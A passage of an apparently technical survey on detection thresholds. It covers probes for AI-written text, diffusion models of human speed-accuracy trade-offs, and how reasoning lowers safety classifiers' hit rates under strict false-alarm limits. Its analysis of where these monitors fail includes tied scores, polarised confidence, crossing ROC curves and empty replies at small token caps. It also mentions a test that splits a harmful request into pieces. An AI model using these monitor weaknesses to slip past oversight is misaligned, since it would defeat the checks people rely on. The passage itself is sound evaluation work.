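The probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d' of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries, but the models' answers were often close to chance. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, so the useful evidence was mostly ordinary vocabulary and style. The models used little of this evidence in their answers.

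On average, assistant training lowered the d' of the answers by 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56. Laubrock also asked the models whether negated statements were true, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and the training often helped with these. The table gives the average change over the three kinds of German text, then d' for negated statements, which the test could measure only up to 4.54.

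| Model | Authorship: average change in d' | Negation: d' before | Negation: d' after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.61 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.44 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.45 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.10 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.36 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.06 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The two Gemma models' results before assistant training are less reliable because these models gave most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False". For every model in the table, probes could already identify the true negated statements perfectly before this training. The training therefore changed how the models used information they already had.

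#### Discriminability below chance

Some models did worse than chance. After assistant training, Qwen3 8B had a d' of −1.01 on the newspaper segments. This corresponds to an AUC of about 0.24, so a randomly chosen AI text scored as more AI-like than a randomly chosen human text only about a quarter of the time.

A badly placed threshold can't cause an AUC below 0.5. Moving the threshold, or adding the same amount to every score, changes how many texts the model calls AI-written but not which texts score higher. An AUC below 0.5 means that AI-written texts tend to score lower than human-written ones. A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates is weaker evidence of this, because it can fall below chance at an extreme threshold when one group's scores are more spread out than the other's.

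On the negated statements, OLMo 2 and Apertus both answered "False" almost every time before assistant training, so both were right about half the time. Assuming equally wide bell curves, moving OLMo 2's threshold to the midpoint would have raised its accuracy to about 66%, while the same change would have lowered Apertus's to about 33%.

Before Apertus received assistant training, a probe trained on simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", ranked negated statements in the wrong order. The model may have ignored the word "not", as the probe appeared to detect whether the city and country belonged together. By that standard, "Bokaro is not in China" looks false because Bokaro and China don't match. After the first stage of assistant training, the same probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

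#### Where the training changed the models

Laubrock traced the changes by copying activations between versions of the same model. On the textbook summaries, Apertus had a d' of 0.43 before assistant training and −0.04 after the first stage of that training. He ran the trained version but replaced some of its activations after layer 16, halfway through the network, with the original version's. Replacing those for the text itself made almost no difference, but replacing those for the question and the other words after the text raised d' to 0.41. By that point in the network, the training had mainly changed how the model used the text when processing the question.

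The training sometimes changed how the models represented the text. In the lower layers of Apertus, part of the change was in the text's activations. When OLMo 2 judged negated statements, copying only the statement's activations from the trained version into the original at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. For authorship, probes at the position where the model gives its answer also became less accurate in four of the six models, for at least one kind of text.

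A probe can read a model's internal representation directly instead of relying on the model's answer, as the AERIC monitor does, but it can fail on material unlike its training data. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper segments to the chat messages, the probes ranked human and AI texts in the wrong order.

#### Training on correct labels

Laubrock also trained the original version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news articles. Adding the judgments raised its d' on new articles from −0.30 to 4.28. Its d' also rose from −0.06 to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and from −0.12 to 1.39 on the textbook summaries, although other models had written the AI texts in those sets.

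On the chat messages, the same labels lowered d' from 0.04 to −0.58. Features that mark AI-written news did not mark AI-written chats in the same way, so the model learned to score human-written chats as more likely to be AI-written than the chats that actually were. Retraining a safety classifier on one kind of request could likewise make it better on that kind and worse on another, and no change of threshold would fix the decline.

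## Decisions that take time: evidence from human experiments

A classifier applies its threshold to a finished score, but a person who screens messages for threats also has to decide when to stop looking. A hurried reviewer may rely on a first impression, while a more careful one rereads the message. Psychologists describe this choice with a stopping boundary, the amount of accumulated evidence at which the decision ends. Moving the boundary changes how much evidence the person gathers before deciding, so it can raise or lower false alarms and misses together.

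### The diffusion model

Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling Response Times for Two Choice Decisions*, describe a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total moves from a starting point to either a positive or a negative boundary. Its average change per unit of time is the drift rate, v. The response time also includes a constant, the non-decision time, for taking in the item and making the response.

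Suppose a reviewer flags a message when the total reaches +a and allows it when the total reaches −a. Unsafe messages push the total up at a rate of v, safe ones push it down at the same rate, and σ is the size of the random noise. From a neutral starting point of 0,

error probability = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/σ²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/σ²)

If safe and unsafe messages are equally common, a total of x means that the odds of the message being unsafe are exp(2vx/σ²), however long the total took to reach x. Every decision ends at +a or −a, so the odds that it is right are always exp(2va/σ²), which gives the first formula. For the second, the total ends a distance a in the right direction after a correct decision and a in the wrong direction after an error. Its average movement in the right direction is a × (1 − 2 × error probability), or a × tanh(va/σ²), and dividing this by v gives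 the average time.

The table sets v and σ to 1 and assumes equal numbers of safe and unsafe messages.

| Setting | Misses | False alarms | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries at ±1, start at 0 | 11.9% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Boundaries at ±2, start at 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.93 |
| Boundaries at ±1, start at 0.5 | 3.2% | 35.6% | 0.61 |
| Boundaries at ±1, start at 0, 0.5 added to both drift rates | 4.7% | 26.9% | 0.76 |

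Doubling the distance to the boundaries cuts both kinds of error by 85%, but the reviewer takes longer to decide. Moving the starting point towards the "unsafe" boundary produces more false alarms and fewer misses, as lowering a threshold does.

The last row shows another way to make the same trade. Starns and Heathcote (2021) explain that each new sample of evidence moves the total up or down according to its distance from a reference value, the drift criterion. Lowering the drift criterion makes every sample count more towards "unsafe" and so adds the same amount to the drift rate for both kinds of message.

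Both of these changes keep the reviewer on the same ROC curve. In the first, third and fourth rows, the odds of flagging an unsafe message are about 55 times the odds of flagging a safe one. This ratio equals exp(4va/σ²), so it doesn't depend on the starting point or the drift criterion. With boundaries at ±2, it is nearly 3,000. The d' calculated from the error rates would vary slightly across the three rows (2.36, 2.22 and 2.29), even though they lie on the same curve, because d' assumes equally wide bell curves, which produce a slightly different ROC curve.

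Error rates therefore can't show which of the two biases is present, but response times can help, because a starting point close to one boundary makes the answer at that boundary faster. *What cognitive processes drive response biases* applied this analysis to people's judgments. The starting point explained the bias when one kind of stimulus was more common, and a shift in the evidence explained it when the researchers moved the cut-off between the two categories. Rewards also move the starting point, according to *The diffusion model visualizer*.

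Stopping once the evidence reaches a boundary is also efficient. Simen, Contreras and colleagues (2009), in *Reward rate optimization in two-alternative decision making*, note that no other model is faster on average for a given accuracy, as long as the evidence has the same strength throughout. A reviewer who spent the same time on every message would need 1.39 units of time per message for an error rate of 11.9%. With boundaries at ±1, the reviewer would reach the same error rate in an average of 0.76 units, because clear cases end early and leave more time for unclear ones.

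### Telling people to be fast or accurate

Experimenters usually move people's boundaries by asking them to respond quickly or to avoid mistakes. For years, many researchers assumed that these instructions changed only the boundaries, which would be a case of selective influence. If so, the drift rate, which represents the quality of the evidence, should depend on how hard the item is and not on how rushed the person is.

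Starns, Ratcliff and White found otherwise in 2012, using a task in which people study a list of words and then judge whether each test word was on it. According to *Support for the Time-Varying Drift Rate Model of Perceptual Discrimination*, the instruction to be fast affected the boundaries, the drift rate and non-decision time.

In *The Hare and the Tortoise*, Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014) tested the assumption with judgments of brightness. Emphasising speed lowered the amount of evidence people required, as expected, but it also lowered the quality of that evidence. Rae and colleagues found this with two leading models of decision-making and with a test that relied on neither. The two models also gave the same result for a new memory experiment and for older data on recognising words.

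By contrast, Voss and colleagues found that speed instructions changed the boundaries and non-decision time but not the drift rate when people judged which of two colours was more common in a patch. *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks* found the same pattern. Its Bayes factor for an effect on drift rate was 0.07, so the data were about 14 times as probable if the instructions had no such effect as if they had one.

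Practice may explain some of the disagreement. In *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, people judged the direction of moving dots over several training sessions. Accuracy instructions raised the boundaries throughout training, but they raised the drift rate significantly only at the beginning. Perhaps hurrying harms people's evidence gathering more when they are new to a task.

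Schumacher, Schnuerch and colleagues (2024), in *Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models*, varied both difficulty and caution in one experiment. Fourteen people made 800 colour judgments each, including practice. The mix of the two colours ranged from 50.5:49.5 to 55:45, and the instruction switched between speed and accuracy every 48 trials. The researchers fitted a diffusion model whose drift rate and boundaries could change from trial to trial, without including the conditions in its input. The estimates closely followed the sequence of changes in the experiment. This is good evidence that drift rate tracks difficulty and the boundaries track caution, but the instructions could also have a smaller effect on drift rate.

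### Comparing explanations of the same data

Researchers can also compare how well different combinations of changes explain a set of decisions. Several of these comparisons use the linear ballistic accumulator, a simpler relative of the diffusion model. It treats a decision as a race between two running totals, one for each answer. Each total starts at a random level and rises at a rate that is constant within a decision but varies between decisions. The first total to reach its boundary determines the answer.

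The result of a model comparison can depend on which models are included. Forstmann and colleagues had 19 people judge whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, with 280 decisions each under instructions to be accurate, to go at their own pace or to be fast. In *Robustly Estimating the Marginal Likelihood for Cognitive Models via Importance Sampling*, Tran, Scharth and colleagues (2019) compared four models of these data and preferred one in which the instructions changed the boundaries and non-decision time. None of the four let the accumulation rates change, so the comparison could not have detected a change in them.

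Dao and colleagues then compared 27 explanations, including many with changing rates. They fitted each to four fifths of the data and checked how well it predicted the rest, repeating this until every fifth had been tested. The 11 best explanations all let the rates change, and the one in which only the boundaries changed came 20th.

Dao and colleagues tested whether the method could have produced this ranking by favouring complicated explanations. In 94 of 100 simulated experiments where only the boundaries changed, it placed the true explanation among its top three. In Rae and colleagues' memory data from 47 people, the five best of 16 explanations also let the rates depend on the instructions.

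The third data set comes from a 2008 experiment by Wagenmakers and colleagues. Seventeen people each decided 1,920 times whether a string of letters was an English word, with instructions that alternated between emphasising speed and accuracy. Tran and colleagues compared five explanations by their marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the parameter values an explanation allows. This average penalises explanations that could have fitted almost any data.

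| What the instructions could change | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −201 |
| Rate for the correct answer | 2,365 |
| Boundaries | 4,959 |
| Rates for both answers | 5,414 |
| Boundaries and rates for both answers | 5,720 |

These are natural logarithms, so the last explanation's lead of about 760 over boundaries alone is overwhelming. In the last explanation, speed instructions lowered the boundaries and raised the rates for both the correct and the wrong answer.

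Tran and colleagues used the same pair of rates for common words, rare words and non-words, although rare words are harder to tell from non-words. That simplification doesn't seem to have produced the result. Dao and colleagues let the rates vary by word type and compared 256 explanations. In eight of the ten best, the instructions still changed the rates, and those eight had higher marginal likelihoods than the other two.

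### Higher rates and better evidence

People in a hurry accumulate evidence faster but make more mistakes. In the race model, high rates for both answers are a sign of urgency, and the quality of the evidence depends on how far the rate for the correct answer exceeds the rate for the wrong one.

Suppose the rates average 3 for the correct answer and 1 for the wrong one, and each varies with a standard deviation of 1. If the boundary is so far away that the starting levels hardly matter, the total with the higher rate reaches it first, and the answer is right about 92% of the time. Raising the averages to 4 and 2 leaves accuracy at 92%, because the difference is still 2. Raising them to 4 and 2.5 lowers it to 86%, even though both averages are higher than the original 3 and 1.

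When the boundary is close, the overall size of the rates also matters, because it changes how much the starting levels affect which answer arrives first. Suppose the boundary is at 4, the correct answer starts at 0 and the wrong answer happens to start at 2. If the correct answer's rate is 3 and the wrong answer's is 1, the correct answer arrives first, after 1.33 units of time against 2. If the rates are 5 and 3, the wrong answer arrives first, after 0.67 against 0.8. The difference between the rates is the same, but the correct answer now has too little time to make up the wrong answer's head start. Lowering the boundary to 2.5 at the original rates would also make the wrong answer arrive first.

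A rise in both rates is therefore not by itself evidence that quality rose or fell. Tran and colleagues do not report the size of the gap between the rates. Rae and colleagues found lower quality in the same word data, which in the race model would mean that speed instructions raised the rate for the wrong answer more than the rate for the correct one.

### Whether the evidence really gets worse

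Critics have two main reasons to doubt that hurrying lowers the quality of evidence. First, different combinations of boundary and drift rate can produce similar behaviour, so an error in estimating one can cause an error in the other. Second, if the model leaves out something that happens during a decision, its estimates may shift to compensate.

The diffusion formulas show how the first problem can arise. Suppose hurrying lowers the boundaries from ±1 to ±0.7 and changes nothing else. Errors rise from 11.9% to 19.8%, and mean decision time falls from 0.76 to 0.42. The analyst observes only total response time and must estimate how much of it was non-decision time. If that estimate is 0.1 too low for the hurried decisions, their decision time appears to be 0.52. The formulas then give boundaries of ±0.78 and a drift rate of 0.90, so the evidence seems to have become 10% weaker. Researchers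 normally fit the whole distribution of response times, which limits such mistakes in estimation but doesn't eliminate them.

The word data are an example of how hard the components can be to separate. In the second-best of Dao and colleagues' 256 explanations, the instructions changed only the rates and non-decision time, not the boundaries. Letting the boundaries change as well made the predictions slightly worse. This leaves some doubt about how much the boundaries moved, although the instructions were meant to move them.

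The second problem concerns evidence that changes during a decision. Smith and Lilburn (2020), in *Vision for the blind*, point out that the diffusion model has no natural way to interpret a fall in drift rate when people are told to respond quickly, because requiring less evidence shouldn't make the evidence worse. They suggest that the strength of the evidence may vary during a decision, while the standard model assumes that it is constant.

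For example, the evidence might grow at a rate of 0.5 during the first half-second, while the eye is still taking in the image, and at 1.5 after that. The average rate would be 0.5 for a decision that took half a second and 1 for a decision that took a full second. A person who hurried would receive the same evidence at each moment and stop sooner, but an analyst who assumed a constant rate would conclude that hurrying had halved the quality of the evidence.

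Smith and Lilburn fitted a model of this kind to judgments of moving dots that Dutilh and colleagues had collected for a blinded comparison, in which analysts tried to infer what the experimenters had changed. A later paper, *"Reliable organisms from unreliable components" revisited*, reports that the model captured the data well. Changing evidence is therefore a workable explanation for those data, but this doesn't show that it also explains results from memory or word recognition. The later paper also still let non-decision time vary with the instructions, because this substantially improved the fit of the standard diffusion model.

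People also change during an experiment. Gunawan, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *Time-Evolving Psychological Processes Over Repeated Decisions*, found that average accuracy in the Forstmann experiment fell from about 90% at the start to just above 80% at the end, a change about as large as the effect of the instructions. Most analyses assume that each person's boundaries and rates stay the same. Because Forstmann and colleagues mixed the three instructions at random, tiredness should have affected all of them about equally, so tiredness alone is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

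None of these objections explains all the findings. Errors in separating the estimates can't easily explain the result of the test by Rae and colleagues that used neither model. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* used five levels of emphasis on speed instead of the usual two, and found patterns that the diffusion model can't produce if only the boundaries move. A model in which the evidence changes over time might still produce them.

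Researchers dispute why hurried people make more mistakes. Hurried people may use less evidence of the same quality, or the evidence they gather may also be worse. Either way, telling people to hurry differs from lowering a classifier's threshold, because hurrying tends to increase both misses and false alarms.

### When one answer is more common

Changing how often each answer is correct is more like moving a threshold. In a second experiment by Wagenmakers and colleagues, 19 people again judged strings of letters, but 75% of the strings were words in some blocks and only 25% in others. In the diffusion model, the starting point should be closer to the more common answer. In the race model, lowering the boundary for that answer has a similar effect.

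Tran and colleagues compared five explanations of this bias. The best one, in which each answer's boundary depended on the mix of words and non-words, had a log marginal likelihood of 8,449. The explanation based on changes in non-decision time scored 8,260, and the one based on changes in the rates scored 7,501. As expected, the estimated boundary was lower for the more probable answer.

However, none of the five explanations combined a change in the boundaries with a change in the rates, and such a combination did best in the experiment on speed. The comparison therefore shows that boundaries are the best single explanation of the bias, but not whether the mix of words also had a smaller effect on the evidence.

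## Reasoning budgets in safety classifiers

People who wait for more evidence tend to make both fewer false alarms and fewer misses. A larger reasoning budget, such as a longer analysis before the verdict, might also reduce both kinds of error in a safety classifier.

A classifier that reasons can still produce a score. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) let the model finish its analysis, add the opening of a verdict, and read the model's probabilities for "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word. The score is the probability of "Unsafe" divided by the sum of the two. To turn reasoning off, they add the same opening directly after the request.

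The model's verdict depends on the request and the analysis it wrote beforehand. Changing the reasoning budget therefore produces new scores for the same requests, and those scores have their own ROC curve.

### Curves that cross

Two ROC curves cross if one has the higher hit rate at low false-alarm rates and the other does at high ones. The table shows an invented example. Without reasoning, the safe and unsafe scores follow equally wide bell curves whose means are two standard deviations apart (a d' of 2). With reasoning, the means are further apart, at three standard deviations of the unsafe scores, but the safe scores are 1.6 times as spread out as the unsafe ones.

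| False-alarm rate | Hit rate without reasoning | Hit rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 3% |
| 1% | 37% | 24% |
| 5% | 64% | 64% |
| 10% | 76% | 83% |
| 20% | 88% | 95% |

Turning reasoning on is better for an operator who can accept false alarms on 10% of safe requests, but worse for one who can accept them on only 1%. The AUC isn't enough to choose between the settings, because it is higher with reasoning (0.94 against 0.92) even though the classifier catches a third fewer harmful requests with reasoning at the 1% limit.

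### Reasoning on and off

Chegini and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier on about 128,000 examples with written reasoning and tested it on nine sets of requests and answers. With reasoning on and the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier caught 76.9% of unsafe items and flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold until the classifier flagged at most 1% of safe items, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe ones. With reasoning off, the same model caught 40.0% of unsafe items at the same 1% limit.

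The table gives accuracy at the default threshold and hit rates at two limits on false alarms, with reasoning on and then off. The averages are weighted by the size of each set.

| Test set | Accuracy, on / off | Hits at 1% false alarms, on / off | Hits at 5% false alarms, on / off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 92.6% / 86.7% | 27.3% / 63.0% | 74.3% / 85.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.4% / 66.6% | 19.0% / 42.1% | 55.0% / 74.9% |
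| AegisSafety | 87.5% / 87.2% | 22.4% / 53.4% | 73.7% / 61.6% |
| WildGuard, requests | 90.4% / 89.2% | 23.7% / 60.2% | 72.1% / 80.0% |
| WildGuard, answers | 75.1% / 65.4% | 6.1% / 21.2% | 45.2% / 37.4% |
| BeaverTails | 77.3% / 75.0% | 8.4% / 30.7% | 36.7% / 58.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 64.5% / 66.0% | 1.9% / 13.0% | 8.8% / 29.9% |
| HarmBench | 70.9% / 83.4% | 0.0% / 21.2% | 0.4% / 52.7% |
| XSTest | 84.8% / 95.7% | 0.0% / 78.2% | 2.6% / 89.7% |
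| Average | 80.6% / 76.9% | 13.8% / 40.0% | 46.0% / 62.6% |

On a small test set, the hit rate at a 1% false-alarm limit can depend on a few safe items, but reasoning lowered it on all nine sets. On AegisSafety and the WildGuard answers, reasoning raised the hit rate at a 5% limit, so the curves with and without reasoning cross on those two sets.

Reasoning does, however, improve accuracy on six of the nine sets, and the study presents this as a trade-off between accuracy and strict limits on false alarms. Some of the gain in accuracy comes only from where the default threshold falls. The published rates imply that about 13% of ToxicChat is unsafe. Moving the threshold to allow 5% false alarms would therefore make the classifier right about 94% of the time without reasoning, compared with the 92.6% it achieved with reasoning.

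Chegini and colleagues write that reasoning generally improves the AUC. Their tables support this for a second task, hallucination detection, in which a model checks whether an answer agrees with a supplied document. Reasoning raised the AUC for seven of ten models on that task. For safety, however, it lowered the AUC of the trained classifier from 0.884 to 0.855. It also lowered the AUC of six of the eight general-purpose models tested without further training, and raised the other two by at most 0.003. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, all eight caught more unsafe items with reasoning off, by about 2 to 24 percentage points.

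On average, the clearest crossover between results with and without reasoning is in hallucination detection. At 1% false alarms, the specialised model Lynx-8B caught 35.4% of unfaithful answers with reasoning and 46.5% without. At 15% false alarms, it caught 77.9% with reasoning and 71.6% without. Reasoning can also help at a strict false-alarm limit. On questions about Covid-19, it raised the hit rate of the model QwQ-32B at 1% false alarms from 26.6% to 70.6%.

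*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports a similar gap at a 1% false-alarm rate, where a classifier without reasoning caught 44.8% of harmful items and a reasoning classifier caught 10.1%. The two classifiers also differ in architecture and size, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Na isolated the effect of reasoning by training the same small Llama model with and without it. The F1 scores were nearly identical, at 81.35 and 81.42, but F1 describes a single operating point, so the two versions could still differ at a 1% false-alarm rate.

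### Extreme scores, reordering and ties

Chegini and colleagues blame polarised scores. With reasoning, most of the trained classifier's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict was wrong. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

Extreme scores can't be the whole explanation. Stretching the scores towards 0 and 1 without reordering them leaves the ROC curve unchanged, so reasoning must have reordered some items or given them the same score.

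One of the study's examples shows that reasoning can change how requests rank. At the start of its reasoning, Llama-3-8B without safety training gave a safe request a 9% probability of being unsafe. By the end, it gave the same request 99%. Stretching would have lowered the 9% score. A change that preserved the ranking could have raised it to 99% only if every request that started above 9% also ended at 99% or more, which is implausible.

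The researchers also averaged the scores of many false alarms at each point in the reasoning and found that the average rose steadily. This is weaker evidence, because they chose items whose scores ended above 0.5. Such items would tend to show a rise even if reasoning moved scores up and down at random.

By their count, Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items without reasoning. Reasoning cleared 705 of these but led the model to flag 63 others, leaving 453 false alarms. A higher threshold couldn't have produced those 63 new flags, because raising a threshold can only remove flags. Despite the drop in false alarms, the model's overall accuracy on the safety sets fell from 80.0% to 77.7%, which implies that reasoning added more misses than it removed false alarms.

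Reasoning can therefore reduce the number of false alarms and still make a strict limit on them harder to meet. If the remaining false alarms have some of the highest scores, the operator can remove them only by raising the threshold above the scores of most unsafe items.

#### How much the scores add to the verdict

The published AUCs give a way to check whether the trained classifier's scores still ranked items within each verdict. The usual definition, which *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) spells out, gives half credit when two items have the same score. If a classifier returned only "safe" or "unsafe", every item with the same verdict would be tied, and its AUC would be

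AUC = ½ × (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate)

On HarmBench with reasoning on, the default threshold gave a hit rate of 89.0% and a false-alarm rate of 44.1%, so the verdicts alone had an AUC of 0.72. The full scores had an AUC of 0.71. On XSTest, the AUC was 0.90 for the verdicts and 0.89 for the scores. Discarding the scores would therefore not have lowered the AUC on either set. On ToxicChat, the scores had a higher AUC than the verdicts, at 0.945 against 0.91.

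This also helps explain why the hit rate on HarmBench was only 0.4% when false alarms were limited to 5%. Flagging one item in twenty at random would be expected to catch 5% of harmful items. Either safe items had the highest scores, or so many items shared the top score that any threshold low enough to flag them broke the limit. Chegini and colleagues don't report how many scores were tied, so both explanations remain possible.

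Rounding can create such ties. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use, has no values between about 0.996 and 1, so two items with probabilities of 0.9985 and 0.9999 would both score 1. Calculating the score at higher precision can avoid this unless the model's raw scores are already equal.

Scores near 0 or 1 can still differ from one another. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of models that mark mathematics answers, between 68% and 96% of scores lay near one end of the scale. Yet one model's scores for 4,883 answers took 418 different values, and another's took 1,686.

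A classifier that doesn't reason can also produce extreme scores, and those scores can rank items well. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, which gives its verdict directly, had a high area under the precision-recall curve but made many errors with more than 90% confidence. An operator should therefore check hit rates at the intended limit rather than judge a classifier by the shape of its score distribution.

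### Confidence stated in words

Some models don't expose probabilities, so developers ask them to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues compared these stated scores with probability-based scores for QwQ-32B at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Score | Hits with reasoning off | Hits with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

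Reasoning lowered the hit rate for probabilities but raised it for stated confidence. Stated confidence still did worse than probabilities in both modes, and with reasoning off its hit rate was zero on five of the nine sets.

The two scores ranked items similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8 in each mode. The main problem with stated confidence is probably ties. If a model assigns 100% confidence to 60% of unsafe items and 3% of safe ones, no threshold can separate the tied items, and an operator who allows at most 1% false alarms catches no unsafe items. Flagging a random third of the tied items would meet that limit and catch 20% of unsafe items, but few operators would want to decide at random.

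Other studies found the same coarseness outside safety. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), about 92% of answers came with the highest possible confidence. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) found that stated confidence often ranked answers well but gave operators very few usable levels. On one set of yes-or-no questions, six models each produced between one and eight. Combining several signals usually produced many more levels but did not reliably improve the ranking.

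### Combining both modes

Chegini and colleagues also averaged each item's score with reasoning on and its score with reasoning off. They published the combined results for five general-purpose models on the same nine safety sets, but not for the trained safety classifier.

| Model | Accuracy: on / off / combined | Hits at 1% false alarms: on / off / combined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 65.8% / 54.5% / 67.2% | 3.5% / 21.7% / 20.0% |
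| Llama-3-8B | 77.7% / 80.0% / 79.0% | 29.5% / 31.8% / 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% / 78.6% / 79.2% | 21.7% / 33.5% / 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.9% / 79.4% / 81.8% | 30.4% / 32.6% / 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8% / 80.5% / 82.2% | 24.1% / 36.1% / 33.0% |

The combined score recovered most of the hits that reasoning lost at the strict 1% limit. In four of the five models, it also matched or slightly exceeded the better mode's accuracy, allowing for a difference of a tenth of a point. At the 1% limit, however, two models caught more with reasoning turned off than with the combined score.

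Polarisation may partly explain why such a simple average works. If reasoning gives two items scores of almost exactly 1, their order in the average depends on their scores without reasoning.

The researchers also told the models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. With reasoning on, this instruction changed the ROC curve, which raising the threshold would not do. QwQ-32B's hit rate on ToxicChat rose from 21.5% to 40.1% at the same false-alarm limit of 1%. The models still did better overall with reasoning off.

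### Averaging repeated samples

Another way to use a reasoning budget is to have the classifier analyse the same item k times and average the scores. If every error were independent between samples, averaging would divide the spread of the scores by the square root of k and multiply d' by the same factor, so four samples would double d'.

But the samples all read the same text. A novelist's question about poisons may look dangerous every time, and averaging can't remove an error that every sample makes. If ρ is the share of the variance in scores, among safe items or among unsafe ones, that all samples have in common, then

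d' of the average = d' of one sample × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ))

The table starts from a d' of 2 for one sample.

| Shared variance (ρ) | 1 sample | 5 samples | 25 samples | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 4.47 | 10.00 | none |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.58 | 2.77 | 2.83 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 2.09 | 2.10 | 2.11 |

The shared part seems to be very large in safety classifiers. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) sampled one classifier repeatedly at a moderate temperature and found that two analyses of the same text led to different verdicts only 2.5% of the time. If the scores are bell-shaped with a d' of 2 and the threshold is at the midpoint, this corresponds to a ρ of about 99%, and no number of samples would raise d' above about 2.01. Na found that a majority vote over several analyses changed 5.1% of verdicts in another classifier.

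These figures count only changes across the default threshold. Scores near the top of the scale, which determine the hit rate under a strict limit on false alarms, could vary more between samples. Averaging might also break ties among them, so an operator would have to measure the effect of averaging at the intended false-alarm rate.

### Graded budgets

Turning reasoning on or off compares only two settings, so it can't show whether the loss at strict limits grows with each paragraph of reasoning or appears with the first sentence and then stops growing. To find out, researchers have to vary the length or effort of the reasoning.

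Some models accept a token limit on reasoning, and others offer a few levels of effort (*HRBench*, 2026). Asking for a short analysis in the prompt is less reliable. In tests reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), such requests failed to control how much the models wrote, and only a hard cap reliably limited it.

Longer reasoning helps in mathematics. In *Mid-Think* (2026), Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 86.3% to 94.4% as its average output was increased in steps from about 900 to 4,900 tokens. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, found much less benefit in safety classification. They trained separate versions of a Llama classifier on analyses of one to ten sentences and compared them with a version trained on full analyses of about 300 tokens.

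| Reasoning | F1 on safety tests | F1 on custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| One sentence | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Full length | 0.841 | 0.878 |

Classifiers that wrote one sentence of reasoning did as well on ordinary safety tests as those that wrote a full analysis. Longer reasoning helped more when the classifier had to apply rules it had not seen in training, such as a ban on tax advice. The extra text may help the model work through unfamiliar rules. But each reasoning budget had its own trained model, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when an operator shortens the reasoning of a single classifier. The F1 scores also don't show the miss rate at a 1% false alarm rate.

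Developers' own reports leave the same gap. OpenAI offers low, medium and high reasoning effort in gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models that classify content under a policy the customer writes. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* says that higher effort lets the model consider more factors. But *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives a single F1 score per model on each of two moderation tests, without separating the effort levels or fixing a false-alarm rate. It does report results by effort level on a multilingual knowledge test, where the larger model's average rises from 78.1% at low effort to 80.9% at high, but this test doesn't measure content classification.

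A related chat model, gpt-oss-120b, did give more safe responses with more reasoning effort in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), which hides a harmful request by splitting it into pieces that the model has to put together. The share rose from 72% at low effort to 91% at medium and 92% at high. Part of that gain could come from a change in criterion.

Recent work on reasoning classifiers often focuses more on response time and computation. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) measured 0.66 seconds per request with reasoning and 0.07 without. *RealGuard* (2026) replaces written reasoning with internal computation, cuts the reasoning tokens by a factor of 82 to 167, and compares F1 with response time. *AdaGuard* (2026) trains a classifier with three reasoning modes by rewarding reasoning that corrects a wrong verdict and penalising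 reasoning that overturns a right one. Because that reward is based on verdicts, it does not directly train the classifier to rank its most suspicious items well.

Hit rates for several lengths of reasoning at a fixed low false-alarm rate are hard to find, but an existing method could measure them. Chegini and colleagues traced the rise from 9% to 99% by stopping the reasoning after each token (word fragment) and recording the score. Doing this for every safe and unsafe item at, say, 50, 100 and 200 tokens would give a ROC curve for each reasoning budget from a single model.

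A budget can also be too small for a classifier to return any verdict. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro as safety judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. All three were nearly perfect with a cap of 500 tokens, but with a cap of 16 they used every token on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. A system would miss every harmful prompt if it treated these empty replies as "safe", or flag every harmless one if it treated them as "unsafe".

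## Thresholds in systems with several stages

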